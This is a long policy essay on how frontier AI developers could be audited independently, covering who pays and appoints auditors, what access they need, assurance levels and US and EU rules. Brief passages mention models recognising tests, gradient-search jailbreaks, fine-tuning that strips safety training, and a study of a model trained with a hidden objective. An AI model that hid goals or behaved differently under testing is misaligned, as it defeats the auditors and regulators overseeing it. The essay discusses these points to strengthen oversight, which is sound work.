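| Design | Who pays the auditor | Who appoints it | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Developer, through the regulator | Regulator | Regulator and developer |
| Common fund | All developers, through a levy | The fund | Regulator and developer |
| Fixed term | Developer, at a fee set in advance | Developer, once | Regulator and developer |
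| Two auditors | Developer pays one directly and one through the regulator | Developer and regulator, one each | Regulator and developer get both |
| Public examiner | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The law | Regulator and developer |
| Regulatory market | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, with government checks |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, out of the premium | Insurer | Insurer |

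### Assignment by a regulator

An auditor that a regulator appoints and pays does not lose next year's work by displeasing the developer. In the earlier condition for honesty, *qL* > *pV*, the chance *p* of losing the client falls almost to zero, so even a small risk of exposure can make honesty more profitable. The developer can still offer the auditor's staff jobs or buy other services from the firm, so the regulator also needs the conflict rules.

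Suppose Larkfield, Tarn and three other developers, Corrie, Holm and Strand, need audits this year. Four auditors are qualified, and each has enough staff for two audits. The regulator first asks the auditors about their skills and business ties, then rules out unsuitable pairings of auditor and developer. Birch has no biologists, so it cannot audit the three developers whose models need biological testing. Cedar's lead staff own shares in Larkfield, and Elm sells security advice to Larkfield and Tarn.

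| | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Eligible | No biologists | Owns shares | Sells advice |
| Tarn | Eligible | No biologists | Eligible | Sells advice |
| Corrie | Eligible | No biologists | Eligible | Eligible |
| Holm | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Strand | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

The regulator then lists every way to assign each developer an eligible auditor, with no auditor doing more than two audits, and picks one at random. If every auditor could audit every developer, there would be 600 possibilities. Ruling out six developer-auditor pairs leaves 45. Larkfield gets Ash in all 45, and Tarn gets Cedar in 29 and Ash in 16.

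Larkfield's auditor is no longer drawn at random, but Larkfield still can't dismiss Ash for a harsh report. However, Larkfield knows years ahead which firm will audit it, so it could tailor its preparations to Ash's usual tests or hire away Ash's biologists. It could also buy consulting from Ash, which would create a conflict of interest and leave Larkfield with no eligible auditor. The regulator could forbid developers to hire any firm in the pool for other work, but some firms might then leave the pool to do consulting instead.

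Lending specialists would help more. If the regulator employed a few biologists and lent them to Birch, the number of possible assignments would rise from 45 to 216, and Larkfield would be equally likely to get Ash or Birch.

Random assignment doesn't make a weak auditor better. Suppose that one of the four auditors catches 30 per cent of serious flaws and the others catch 80 per cent, and that there are no conflicts or missing skills. A developer with a serious flaw would hire the weak auditor if it could choose. A random draw raises the average chance of catching the flaw from 30 to 67.5 per cent. But in 510 of the 600 possible assignments, at least one developer gets the weak auditor, and with so few developers, that could be the one with the most dangerous model.

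Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest that a public body instead appoint auditors from a pool according to their skills. An auditor that wants another appointment then has to impress the public body rather than the developer. Stein and colleagues warn that public tendering can be slow, though standing agreements with accredited experts could speed it up. They also note that many publicly appointed auditors in other fields have conflicts of interest, for instance because they do consulting as well.

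Choosing auditors by expertise gives officials more discretion, and developers could lobby them for a friendly auditor. A government could also assign the harshest auditor to a company that had criticised it. Drawing at random from the two or three most suitable auditors would limit both problems, but for some developers there may be only one suitable auditor.

### A levy paid into a common fund

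Under a plan published in Tech Policy Press, leading developers would pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At mid-2025 spending levels, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them.

This would be a lot of money for such a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, $20 million from each of five developers would pay for 250 of them. But in the first few years, much of the money might go toward higher salaries for the same people, since training new ones takes time. Fathom reports that Anthropic's proposal also includes pooled funding to help increase the supply of evaluators.

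A common fund protects auditors only if it also controls appointments. If the fund paid whichever auditor the developer named, a harsh auditor could still lose the client and its future fees. But a fund that both appoints and pays auditors needs protection from its largest contributors. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that provides $50 million of a $120 million fund can threaten to withdraw 42 per cent of the fund's income unless it gets an auditor it likes.

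The plan in Tech Policy Press faces this risk because it would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum's members. A compulsory levy would remove the risk and stop developers from leaving their rivals to pay. The government would have to define which spending counts towards the levy, which could be difficult for a company that uses the same data centres for AI and other services.

Competition law is another obstacle. Rival companies that jointly decide which auditors get work could be accused of running a cartel, which is one reason the plan puts an independent non-profit in charge.

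### Terms that the developer cannot end

A cheaper reform would let the developer choose its auditor once, for the single five-year term described earlier. The law would fix the fee at the start, and only the regulator could dismiss the auditor. An auditor that wrote a harsh report in the second year would then lose no income over the remaining three.

However, a developer that picked a lenient auditor would keep it for the whole term, and auditors would have a reason to seem agreeable to other developers that were choosing one. Long terms may also encourage leniency because people get used to each other. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before.

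Fixed terms would work better if the regulator appointed the auditor. But they would also keep a bad auditor in place longer, so the regulator would need back-checks to find out which auditors to replace.

### Two auditors, one chosen by each side

The developer and the regulator could each choose an auditor, with both auditors examining the same model and writing separate reports. Suppose that the developer picks the weak auditor, which catches 30 per cent of serious flaws, and the regulator picks one that catches 80 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them catches a flaw is

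1 − (0.7 × 0.2) = 86 per cent

The regulator's auditor would have caught 80 per cent alone, so the developer's auditor adds six percentage points and perhaps doubles the cost. Its main value may be to protect the developer by giving it an expert who can answer a mistaken or hostile report. Over several years, comparing the pairs of reports would also show which audit firms tend to miss things.

Two honest auditors will often disagree. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. The law would therefore need a rule for which report counts. Letting the developer rely on the more favourable report would allow it to shop for opinions, while always following the stricter one would let a single overcautious auditor hold up a safe model. A third auditor could settle disputes, but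 five developers already need ten audits under this design, and the four auditors in the example can do only eight.

### Examination by a public body

Government examiners would not compete for clients. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to examine every covered developer from the start. The examiners would test models, check that the developer followed its safety framework, and judge whether the framework was adequate. A private verification market might supplement them later.

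Stein and colleagues studied nine audit regimes in high-risk industries to see when public bodies do the auditing themselves. Public bodies tend to do more of it when outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks are uncertain, checking is costly and the information is sensitive. Aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants are examples. Private auditors do more when there are many products to check and the tests are standardised, as with radio devices.

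Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle most governance and security audits and standard benchmark tests. At Larkfield, a government biologist with a security clearance might test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, while a private auditor checked who had approved the release.

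This is a sensible division, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein and colleagues looked at who audits each industry but did not measure how well the audits work. They assume that a regime is more effective when its auditors suit the industry's risks.

Staffing would be the main cost. A single threat might require up to a dozen auditors, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds. They scaled staffing levels in other fields to the American generative AI industry of 2024, which was worth $25 billion. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these figures rough, and the industry has grown since, although the number of developers to examine matters more than their revenue. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI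 Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far less.

Public examiners also miss problems. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had exposed the problem. The Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks to assess medical devices that use AI.

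An agency without enough staff may hand the work back to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of its aircraft, including the 737 MAX. A flawed control system on that aircraft contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, as Schwab recounts. A government that buys a developer's models for its armed forces, or hopes to stay ahead of a foreign rival, also has its own reasons to want a favourable result and avoid delaying the next release. Giving the agency its own income from industry fees and requiring it to publish its conclusions would protect it from some of this pressure.

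### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes keeping the developer's choice but changing what auditors compete on. The government would decide what results it wants and license several private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which one and switch later. A private regulator would do more than an auditor, since it could write rules for its clients, monitor them and fine them.

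Hadfield and Clark argue that governments are too slow to invent the technology needed to oversee AI, and that leaving the task to developers lets companies decide questions that belong to the public. A market of private regulators would attract investors and engineers, while elected governments would still set the goals. Licensed regulators would all have to meet those goals, so they would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they deliver.

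One proposal uses the example of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license companies whose methods justify "high confidence" that attackers could not get such help from the model. The panel would keep checking the companies' work and could replace its general standard with specific measures as it learned more.

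#### Would competition reward leniency?

Weil objects that developers will look for the most lenient independent verification organisation, and the same objection applies to private regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They say their model works only if governments are willing to suspend or revoke the regulators' licences.

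Whether the model can avoid a race to the bottom depends on how well the government can measure results. For self-driving cars, another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, it can count accidents. A private regulator whose clients crash too often would soon lose its licence, so the others could safely compete on price. Biological attacks would hopefully be so rare that most years would pass without one whether a regulator was careful or careless, so the expert panel would have to judge regulators' methods instead. A private regulator could then save its clients money by testing a little less thoroughly than the panel realised.

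Hadfield and Clark hope that competitors will expose one another's cheating, and they point out that a government can watch five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. That helps in an industry with 1,000 companies, but at the frontier there may be about as many regulators as developers, so the government would save little effort by watching the regulators instead. Hadfield and Clark also say that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market. They expect a global market to add customers, because a private regulator could hold licences in many countries. But the frontier developers are usually the same companies in each country, so more licences would bring in few new clients.

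They also want switching to be easy, so that private regulators have to keep improving. But easy switching raises *p*, the chance that a strict regulator loses its client. Bova's refundable payments were meant for this kind of market, but they too work only if the government can measure results.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea but would make participation voluntary. The private bodies would compete with each other and with the ordinary legal system, which a developer could prefer. Ball suggests ways to limit conflicts of interest, such as making staff sell their shares in developers or capping the proportion of staff who have worked in the industry. These rules address ties to particular companies, but the bodies would still need to attract clients, and that need is stronger when developers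 can decline to take part.

A government could keep the licences and the private investment but assign clients to the private regulators itself. The regulators would then have to impress the government to get more work, and they would no longer lose clients for being strict. However, they would have less reason to cut costs, and the government would have to set their fees.

### Insurers that commission audits

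In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes replacing auditors hired by developers with insurers. Every frontier developer would carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do so, before setting a price. Because the insurer would pay the claims, underestimating the risk would cost it money. It could make cover conditional on safety improvements and would keep monitoring the developer throughout the policy.

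Insurers have paid for safety testing in other industries. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could cause fires in the buildings they covered. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. In both cases, the insurers would lose money if the results were too lenient.

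The developer would still choose its insurer and could shop for the one with the fewest demands. But an insurer that charges too little or skips its checks expects to lose money, whereas an auditor that skips its checks expects to keep its client. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which Weil thinks it could do without judging AI models itself.

This depends on courts holding developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in their *Liability and Insurance Comments* on a draft report by a California working group, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If victims can't prove which model harmed them, the insurer doesn't pay and so has little reason to care about that harm.

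#### Pricing rare and correlated losses

An insurer can learn the price of common accidents from its claims. It learns almost nothing about rare ones. Suppose that each of five developers has a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year. After ten years, or 50 developer-years, the chance that none has happened is

0.999⁵⁰ = 95 per cent

Ten years without a loss would hardly help an insurer tell whether the yearly chance of one is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because a clean record is very likely either way. For $10 billion of cover, the expected yearly claims are $10 million at the higher chance and $100,000 at the lower.

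Weil replies that insurers can set a premium they are willing to accept without knowing the probability. They insured satellite launches before any losses were on record, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. If a developer's system is hard to assess, the insurer can charge more, which gives the developer a reason to disclose more about it. The premium could be based on evidence available before any accident, such as the amount of computation used in training and the results of safety tests.

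However, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Weil also cites cyber insurance as a precedent, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Cyber insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it. If AI insurers did the same, compulsory insurance would make developers pay premiums without subjecting them to a serious audit.

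Losses that happen together are harder to insure than separate ones. Suppose one insurer gives each of the five developers $10 billion of cover against an accident that has a one in 100 chance of happening each year. If the accidents are independent, two or more happen in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. If the developers all rely on the same flawed safeguard, there could be a one in 100 chance each year of all five claiming at once, and the insurer would need $50 billion to pay them. Average yearly claims are $500 million either way, but in the second case the insurer has to hold far more capital and charge a higher premium to cover the cost of holding it.

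Covering the whole industry could also have an advantage. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, a company that insures most of a neighbourhood gains when one house becomes fire-resistant, because the neighbouring houses are safer too. Similarly, an insurer covering all five developers would gain from fixing a flaw they shared. It would also be in a strong position to set terms, since the developers would have no other insurer to turn to.

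#### How a cap on cover weakens the insurer's interest

No insurer can promise to pay for an unlimited loss. Suppose Larkfield has $10 billion of insurance against two risks, a cyberattack and the $5 trillion catastrophe from the earlier examples.

| | Cyberattack | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $2 billion | $5 trillion |
| Yearly chance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected yearly loss to society | $20 million | $500 million |
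| Expected yearly loss to the insurer | $20 million | $1 million |

An audit that halved the chance of the cyberattack would save the insurer $10 million a year. One that halved the chance of the catastrophe would save it only $500,000, although society would gain $250 million. The insurer would have good reason to send security experts to Larkfield, but much less reason to pay biologists to test whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Even with ten times as much cover, the insurer would save $5 million, or 2 per cent of the benefit to society.

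A developer with a market value of $1.3 trillion could probably pay the first $10 billion of damages itself, so the cover would also do little to extend its liability. Victims would still benefit from the insurer's money if the developer's value collapsed after a catastrophe. But insurance adds most to a developer's incentives when it covers losses the developer could not pay.

Weil accepts that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium, because an insurer that could never pay for them has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that insurers can't price. He also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting model weights and monitoring agents, reduce the chance of a catastrophe too. He is probably right about cyberattacks and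 models that escape control, but his argument is less convincing for Larkfield's pathogen filter, which might prevent very few ordinary claims.

Governments could cover part of the larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operators of all licensed American nuclear reactors have to help pay for a serious accident at any one reactor. Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI, which would give developers a reason to care about one another's safety. The American scheme for terrorism losses covers up to $100 billion a year, but Congress could set a higher limit for AI. For comparison, Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

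A free government guarantee would leave insurers and developers with little reason to prevent the losses it covered. Trout (2024) proposes that the government charge for the guarantee by requiring developers to join a public scheme and pay a fee based on their risk, with no insurer in between. The government would then have to judge the risk itself, so the scheme would need public examiners or government-appointed auditors. Trout notes that even governments couldn't pay for a disaster that threatened human survival.

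Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes. They would receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their investment if a defined catastrophe occurred. They would put up the money in advance, so there would be no risk of their being unable to pay. Investors would also want an accurate audit before buying, and might pay for one themselves. But a $10 billion bond would cover only 0.2 per cent of a $5 trillion loss.

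## What auditors must be able to see

Even a skilled, independent auditor appointed by a regulator needs to see more than a developer's customers do. With only a customer's access, the auditor can find faults in the public product but can't check what the company says about its tests, its unreleased models or its decisions. Larkfield's adequacy assessor showed, just by querying the model, that it was more dangerous than its score suggested. But she couldn't have learned from the model's answers whether Larkfield's staff had already seen the same result and left it out of the file.

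### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what it lets the auditor see and do. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model any input and read the output, but cannot see how the model produced it. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input), and can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Outside-the-box access covers resources beyond the model, such as training data, code, documentation, the company's own test results and help from its staff.

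There is also a wide range of "grey-box" access, in which the auditor sees some of the model's workings. For example, a developer might reveal the probability the model gave each possible next word, but not let the auditor retrain the model.

Larkfield might make four claims that need different kinds of access to check:

| Larkfield's claim | Querying the model | Inspecting or retraining it | Documents, data and staff |
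|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help make pathogens | Can disprove it but not prove it | Finds failures faster | Show which failures staff already know about |
| The model lacks the dangerous knowledge | Weak evidence | Retraining can bring out hidden knowledge | Show what went into the training data |
| Staff tested the version that Larkfield released | Little evidence | Can show whether two versions match | Test logs and version records |
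| The head of safety could have stopped the release | No evidence | No evidence | Decision records and interviews |

#### Querying the model

An auditor can't prove that a model never fails, however many good answers it gives. Suppose Larkfield's model gives dangerous help in response to one in every 100,000 risky requests. An auditor who sends 20,000 such requests at random has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure. She would need to send about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If users send a million risky requests a day, the model will fail about ten times a day. A skilled auditor does better by choosing the requests most likely to make the model fail, but she has to guess which those are.

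Black-box tests can also mislead. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and an auditor who sees only the final output can't study the two separately. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which limits what any evidence from their behaviour can show. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

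An auditor with white-box access to an AI system can run every black-box test as well. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The claim has some truth, since the code that runs a model reveals little about what the model has learned, but Casper and colleagues call it unsubstantiated.

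#### Inspecting and retraining it

White-box access lets auditors search for failures with much less guesswork. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to work towards an input that defeats the safeguards. Such inputs often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones.

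Retraining helps an auditor tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or only declines to share it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. If Larkfield's model starts giving expert advice on pathogens after such fine-tuning, it probably already had the knowledge, and a thief who stole the weights could get at it too. The auditor has to choose her examples carefully, because examples that contained pathogen methods would teach the model the knowledge she was testing for.

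Looking inside a model can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Conversations can show only that it hasn't done so yet. But if a program trained on the model's activations can't tell whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to that information. A better program might still find the information, and researchers don't yet understand the internals of frontier models well enough to show that an entire model is free of faults this way.

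A later experiment supports the case for deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much the access helped. The experiment also doesn't show that access to the weights alone would have been enough, because one of the methods that worked was searching the training data.

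#### Documents, data and staff

Outside-the-box access helps an auditor trace a problem to its cause. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. An auditor who reads the developer's internal test results can also spend her time on what the staff did not try. At Larkfield, an auditor with the complete log might find that staff ran the pathogen test three times and filed only the lowest score, which she could not learn from any number of queries to the model.

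### From the model to the whole company

When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers were known to give outside auditors little more than black-box access and basic documentation. Some now voluntarily share unreleased models and the reasoning that models write before they answer. But an auditor who studies one model thoroughly can still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor treats one part of a developer's work as if it represented the rest.

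For example, Larkfield's public chatbot might be well controlled while its engineers use a version with far wider permissions inside the company. Safe components can also become dangerous when combined, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat carries it out in small steps once it has tools. Strong security on the public website is little use if Larkfield keeps the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

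For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a company's models and also how it uses its computing hardware and makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal work that the company didn't mention, which an auditor who could only query models would miss. Suppose Larkfield's chips were busy for 10 million hours last quarter, but the projects it has described to the auditor account for only 8 million. The other 2 million hours may reflect poor bookkeeping, or Larkfield may have used them for a training run it has not disclosed.

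### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems even if one spent three weeks querying a single model and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The forecasts in the last column date from January 2026.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What it still takes on trust | When feasible |
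|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, selected documents, key staff | Most of what the company says about its training and its other work | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, decision records, staff from several departments | That the records it did not sample are honest and complete | Early to mid-2026 |
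| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, all training data, relevant internal messages, any decision it wants to examine | That nobody has tampered with the hardware or the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves, sites and staff at short notice | Very little | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at AAL-1 can run her own private tests with the safety filters on and off, but she concentrates on one system and relies on formal statements from staff for much of the rest. She can report that she found no glaring problems.

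At AAL-2, the auditor begins to check those statements. She repeats a sample of the company's tests, tests the model with all safeguards removed, and asks staff whether decisions actually follow the written policy. She can also record a statistical signature of the model she examined and compare it with that of the model customers use. She would probably catch an honest mistake but might miss deliberate deception.

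Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in 2026 only if the industry invested in standard methods and better ways to protect secrets. The METR team now working inside Anthropic has some of what AAL-2 requires, including time and contact with staff. But one voluntary arrangement doesn't show that auditors could work this way at every large developer.

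The top two levels need tools that do not yet work well enough. At AAL-3, auditors would continuously monitor the company's models and computing, use cryptographic records to confirm how each model was made, and study the inside of every model in depth. Interpretability, the field that does this last kind of work, is still too immature. At AAL-4, auditors would assume the company might be actively trying to deceive them. They would need chips that can prove what they are running, and several separate teams that share no tools or suppliers. They might also destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering.

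There are organisational obstacles too, since few companies would welcome outsiders who could read internal messages about safety for years and investigate any decision. Brundage and colleagues say their dates for both levels are uncertain and depend on large investments starting soon.

### What the laws guarantee

None of the American audit laws and bills described here specifies an assurance level. They entitle the auditor to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but differ in what that covers.

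| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff, systems and other information | The same, without redactions |
| Speed | Not stated | "Timely" | "Timely", on request |
| Limits on the developer's security rules | None stated | None stated | Reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
| Report must describe limits on access | No | No | Yes, if material |
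| Penalty for refusing access | Not listed separately | Up to $1m a day, or a court order | Up to $1m a day, or a court order |

The Illinois Act gives auditors access to materials, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has to publish, but does not mention access to staff or systems. This omission is odd because the Act also requires the auditor to assess whether senior staff have real authority over safety. An auditor would want to interview those staff, and to run a few tests on the model to check whether the logs are accurate. A cooperative developer would presumably agree to both, but an uncooperative one could hand over only documents and argue that it had met its duty.

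Illinois also lets developers forbid auditors to take notes, copy documents or remove documents from the premises. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for large developers, and neither text requires the restrictions to be reasonable. Each restriction can be sensible for some documents, such as a pathogen recipe that a model produced in testing. But Larkfield's compliance auditor recomputed the test score from a log of 200 answers, which she couldn't have done from memory.

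The U.S. House bill is stricter for very large developers, which may impose only reasonable security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A total ban on notes would probably fail that test, while a ban on copying the weights would pass. Strangely, the clause doesn't mention public safety or national security, although the rule for large developers does. Most of the dangerous information about a model would also count as confidential business information, but a developer might have to argue this before restricting access to a pathogen recipe.

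An IVO's report must also describe any material limit on its access. At the lower tier and in Illinois, the auditor has to describe the information it reviewed but not the information it asked for and didn't get, so a reader might not find out that an auditor that read 40 documents had asked for 60.

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about models. Signatories agree to give evaluators adequate access, which can include activations and other internal data where appropriate, as well as information such as training data and earlier test results. After release, they also agree to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions and to those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already accepted. These terms are designed for evaluating a model, so they would not necessarily let an outsider see how executives decided to release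 it.

All these rights help a strict auditor deal with an uncooperative developer, but a friendly auditor may never use them. If Larkfield's chosen auditor is content with the public model and a slide presentation, no access clause requires it to examine more. A law could prevent this by listing what every auditor must examine, such as the complete test logs and the model without its filters. The FRONTIER Act allows such a list for IVO assessments because it requires the Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for them. For audits of large developers, the Act refers only to generally accepted methods, and few of these exist in frontier AI.

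### Who decides what is necessary

Suppose an auditor wants to fine-tune Larkfield's model to look for hidden knowledge of pathogens. Larkfield replies that its framework never mentions fine-tuning, so the test isn't necessary to audit compliance with it. The auditor says that Larkfield promised in the framework to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, and that she can't check this any other way. Both positions are reasonable, and neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act provides a quick way to settle the dispute.

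Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can refer a refusal to the federal Attorney General or to state attorneys general who have opted in. Those officials can ask a court for a penalty or an order to comply. An auditor that depends on Larkfield for next year's contract may not want to make that referral, and a court case could also outlast the audit. By contrast, the bill gives the Under Secretary 30 days to rule when an official thinks a developer has cut too much from the published version of an IVO's report.

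The Illinois Act does not list refusing an auditor access as a punishable violation, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit done without the necessary materials was not the audit the Act requires.

IVOs have one strong reason to insist, because the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO departs from the plan in its licence application in a way that materially impairs its work. An IVO whose plan includes fine-tuning could lose its licence by giving in to Larkfield. But the rule also gives applicants a reason to ask for little in their plans, so its effect depends largely on how closely the Under Secretary reads them.

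Developers also need protection, because auditors can ask for too much. Casper and colleagues point out that a harmless-looking request can be dangerous. Sharing a small part of a model's weights would probably reveal little, but sharing certain calculations that combine weights with activations could let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest that developers should be able to challenge particular requests and have a third party rule on them.

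Whoever decided these challenges would need technical advisers and a short deadline. One workable rule would let the auditor go ahead, under supervision at the developer's offices, unless the regulator rejected the request within, say, ten working days. The Under Secretary could probably create such a procedure for IVOs by regulation, since the bill allows any rules reasonably necessary to run the IVO system.

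### Protecting secrets during the audit

A developer can let an auditor run whatever tests she likes on a model without letting her copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The auditor writes a test, the developer's own servers run it on the model, and she gets the result. OpenAI offered customers a limited version of this when it let them fine-tune GPT-3.5 remotely. Designing a service that permits every useful test but leaks nothing is still an open problem.

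Alternatively, a developer could give auditors full access to a mock model and mock data, let them take their time building tests, and then run the finished tests on the real model and data. This would work well for routine checks, but less well for an investigation in which auditors use each result to decide what to ask next.

For unrestricted white-box access, the auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's premises, on equipment that isn't connected to anything else. Other dangerous technologies are already inspected on site. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. On-site work costs more and reduces the number of experts who can take part, but it makes copying a model much harder.

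Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material for the auditor when it is too sensitive to show anybody. The auditor would have to rely on the summary, but would have little reason to trust it if the developer chose the system or used the model under audit to write it.

Auditors need to keep their test questions secret. When an auditor tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions and train its next model to answer them. Signatories of the EU code agree not to train on evaluators' test material without permission. American laws could include the same rule, since otherwise each audit would make the next one less reliable.

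### Time, and changes after the audit

A developer can weaken an audit by responding slowly, even if it never refuses a request. If Larkfield takes three weeks to answer each request, and each answer raises another question, an IVO has time for only eight rounds in the six months between reports. The FRONTIER Act requires "timely" access but sets no number of days, and Illinois doesn't mention speed. The EU code treats 20 business days as a sign of adequate time for testing most risks. That is about as long as the shortest AAL-1 audits and far less than the months AAL-2 requires.

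Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Suppose Larkfield's filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50. The auditor tests the filter and finds it adequate. A month later, customers complain about harmless questions being blocked, and an engineer raises the limit to 80. The model has not changed since the audit, but its safeguards are much weaker, and Larkfield can still truthfully say that the model passed.

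Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Changes to a model's tools, its instructions or the way the company routes requests can have similar effects. The researchers want each audit report to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For Larkfield's clean report, one condition might be that the filter blocks scores above 50. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as management once a year, look again after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously.

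Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's monitoring is continuous, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a safety incident or a "substantial modification" of the model. The bill defines such a modification as a significant change in deployment, such as adding a new feature or releasing the model's weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Larkfield might argue that a new limit on a filter is neither a feature nor significant. The Under Secretary has to write more detailed criteria, which would be most useful if they explicitly covered weakened safeguards.

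The IVO also has to hear about the change. It has a right to information on request, but it can't request records of a change it doesn't know about. In Illinois, an auditor might not notice the new limit until the following year's audit.

### Auditors inside the company

An auditor who works at the developer's offices every day is more likely to hear that an engineer has changed the filter. She can attend the meeting, read the internal discussion and ask questions before anyone has prepared an answer. Anthropic has voluntarily let METR do something similar since October 2026.

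On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed AB 1, a bill that would require large frontier developers to host embedded evaluators assigned by the state (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act*, 2026). A developer counts as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, even if it has not yet sold anything. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, when outsiders would otherwise know least about them.

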